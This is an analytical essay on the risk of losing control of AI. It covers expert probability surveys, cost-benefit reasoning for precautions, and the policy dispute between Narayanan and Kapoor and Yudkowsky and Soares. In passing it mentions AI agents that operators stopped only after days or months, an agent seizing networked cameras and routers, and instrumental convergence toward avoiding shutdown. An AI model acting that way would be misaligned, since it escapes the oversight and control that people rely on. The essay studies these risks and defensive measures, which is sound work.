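The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way for people to regain it. According to the report, published in February, existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working on their own. The report also describes wide disagreement among experts about how likely loss of control is. The summer's incidents do not meet its definition, because the operators stopped the agents, though in some cases only after days or months.

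Surveys have measured the disagreement. Katja Grace and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with three groups receiving different versions of the question.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
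|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, which is inconsistent. Disasters caused by people's inability to control AI are only some of the disasters that AI advances could cause, so they cannot be more probable than the whole group. Different people answered the two versions, but the wording, which prompts respondents to imagine a particular story, probably explains more of the gap than chance differences between the groups. Only about 15 percent of the researchers the team contacted took part, and being good at building AI does not make someone good at forecasting its effects.

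People with a record of accurate forecasts gave much lower figures than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier prediction contests, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000. The median was 3 percent among AI specialists and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, and months of discussion did little to narrow the difference. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years, so their record is weaker evidence about 2100.

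Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that some disagreement among experts comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

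None of these questions mentions locks, boilers or any other networked device. They measure opinion about AI as a whole, and someone who answered 10 percent may have been thinking of a virus or a war. We therefore can't infer from the answers how likely a program is to cause a disaster through the internet of things.

### A calculation with a missing number

The usual way to decide whether a precaution is worth its price is to compare its cost with the loss it can be expected to prevent:

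expected loss prevented = *p* × *r* × *L*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm without the precaution, *r* is the share of that probability it removes, and *L* is the size of the loss.

Suppose the company considers fitting 120 entrances with handles that always open the door from either side in an emergency. At 250 dollars each, the handles cost 30,000 dollars. Suppose also that they prevent nearly every death from a locked entrance, and that the company values a death at 5 million dollars, roughly as safety regulators might. The handles are worth their price if the chance of such a death over the handles' lifetime is above 30,000 / 5,000,000, or 0.6 percent. The company can estimate that chance because locks have failed for many ordinary reasons and insurers keep records.

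Suppose a government is considering a programme to secure its country's networked equipment. The programme would cost 10 billion dollars and halve the probability that an AI system causes a disaster costing 1 trillion dollars within the next 30 years. These figures are invented.

| Probability of the disaster without the programme | Expected loss prevented | Worth 10 billion dollars? |
|---|---|---|
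| 0.1% | 0.5 billion | No |
| 0.38% | 1.9 billion | No |
| 2% | 10 billion | Breaks even |
| 5% | 25 billion | Yes |
| 10% | 50 billion | Yes |

Two of the rows use the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and the researchers' 5 percent. Those estimates were for extinction, not this disaster, but they show how far apart informed people can be. The programme would be well worth its cost at 5 percent but a waste of money at 0.38 percent. The value of *r* matters just as much. If the programme removed a tenth of the probability instead of half, it would break even only at 10 percent.

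If a possible loss is large enough, its probability can become almost irrelevant. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom assumed that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future if humanity survives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million, lives in expectation. On that basis, any precaution that reduces the risk at all would justify almost any expense. The calculation does not help in choosing between precautions, and one that raised the risk by the same tiny amount would lose 100 million lives in expectation.

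Narayanan and Kapoor think such calculations cannot guide policy on AI. An insurer can price the risk of a car accident because there have been many similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. Catastrophes caused by AI have no record of similar events and no precise model. They compare the risk to that of the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was always either going to hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative in this sense, because research might show that the real risk is zero.

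Kelly also compares superhuman AI to an asteroid impact. He considers superhuman AI a remote threat that deserves some attention. Similarly, he supports the people who look for dangerous asteroids, but he would not let the possibility of an impact govern city planning. This advice is sensible when looking takes few resources and a discovery leaves time to act. It is less sensible for equipment that stays in use for decades, because a city may install it before knowing whether the threat is real and then have to keep using it.

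When nobody can measure *p*, it makes sense to prefer precautions that are worth taking over a wide range of values. The door handles are a small example, because they also help in a power cut or a burglary, and the company can justify them even if it thinks the worry about clever programs is nonsense. *Radical Optionality*, a policy proposal, takes a similar approach for governments. It assumes a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years and deep uncertainty about how, and it recommends building the capacity to respond to many different outcomes.

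### What both sides can support

Many measures that would make networked devices safer have this property. Better passwords and prompt repairs would have hindered the Mirai botnet, and they would also hinder an agent that tried to take control of cameras and routers. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. The heating program could not then send commands to a lock. They also want designers to make actions reversible and to have equipment default to a safe state when it malfunctions. Manual fallback, which the guidance on operational technology already advises, serves the same purpose.

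Kapoor and Narayanan warn that power grids, hospitals and schools remain poorly defended, and want experts to use AI to find the weak points before attackers do. They list transparency, outside audits and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures both sides accept, and the 2025 essay adds incident reporting and whistleblower protection. In their view, the American federal government had taken no concrete action on the agreed measures by 2026 beyond some preliminary efforts. Yudkowsky and Soares have no reason to oppose these measures, but they think the measures would not stop the machine they fear.

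The main dispute is about limiting the technology itself. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban on work toward superhuman AI, with monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan oppose requiring government approval for each new model or forbidding developers to publish models for anyone to run. They consider chip export controls a modest step and accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

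Both sides compare AI with nuclear weapons but draw opposite conclusions. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons partly because making them requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. Yudkowsky and Soares think advanced chips could be a similar bottleneck for AI. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the methods are widely known and publicly available models are only months behind the best. Whether AI can be restricted in the same way depends largely on how much computing power a dangerous system will need, which is also unknown.

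They also disagree about whether only a few organisations should be able to build powerful models. That would make a ban easier to enforce, but Narayanan and Kapoor fear that many applications would then depend on the same few models and share their faults. For networked devices, a government could avoid part of this conflict by letting only a few companies develop the most powerful models while forbidding any one service to control more than, say, 100,000 water heaters. That limit would still work if somebody found a much cheaper way to train a model, which might suddenly make a restriction on chips ineffective.
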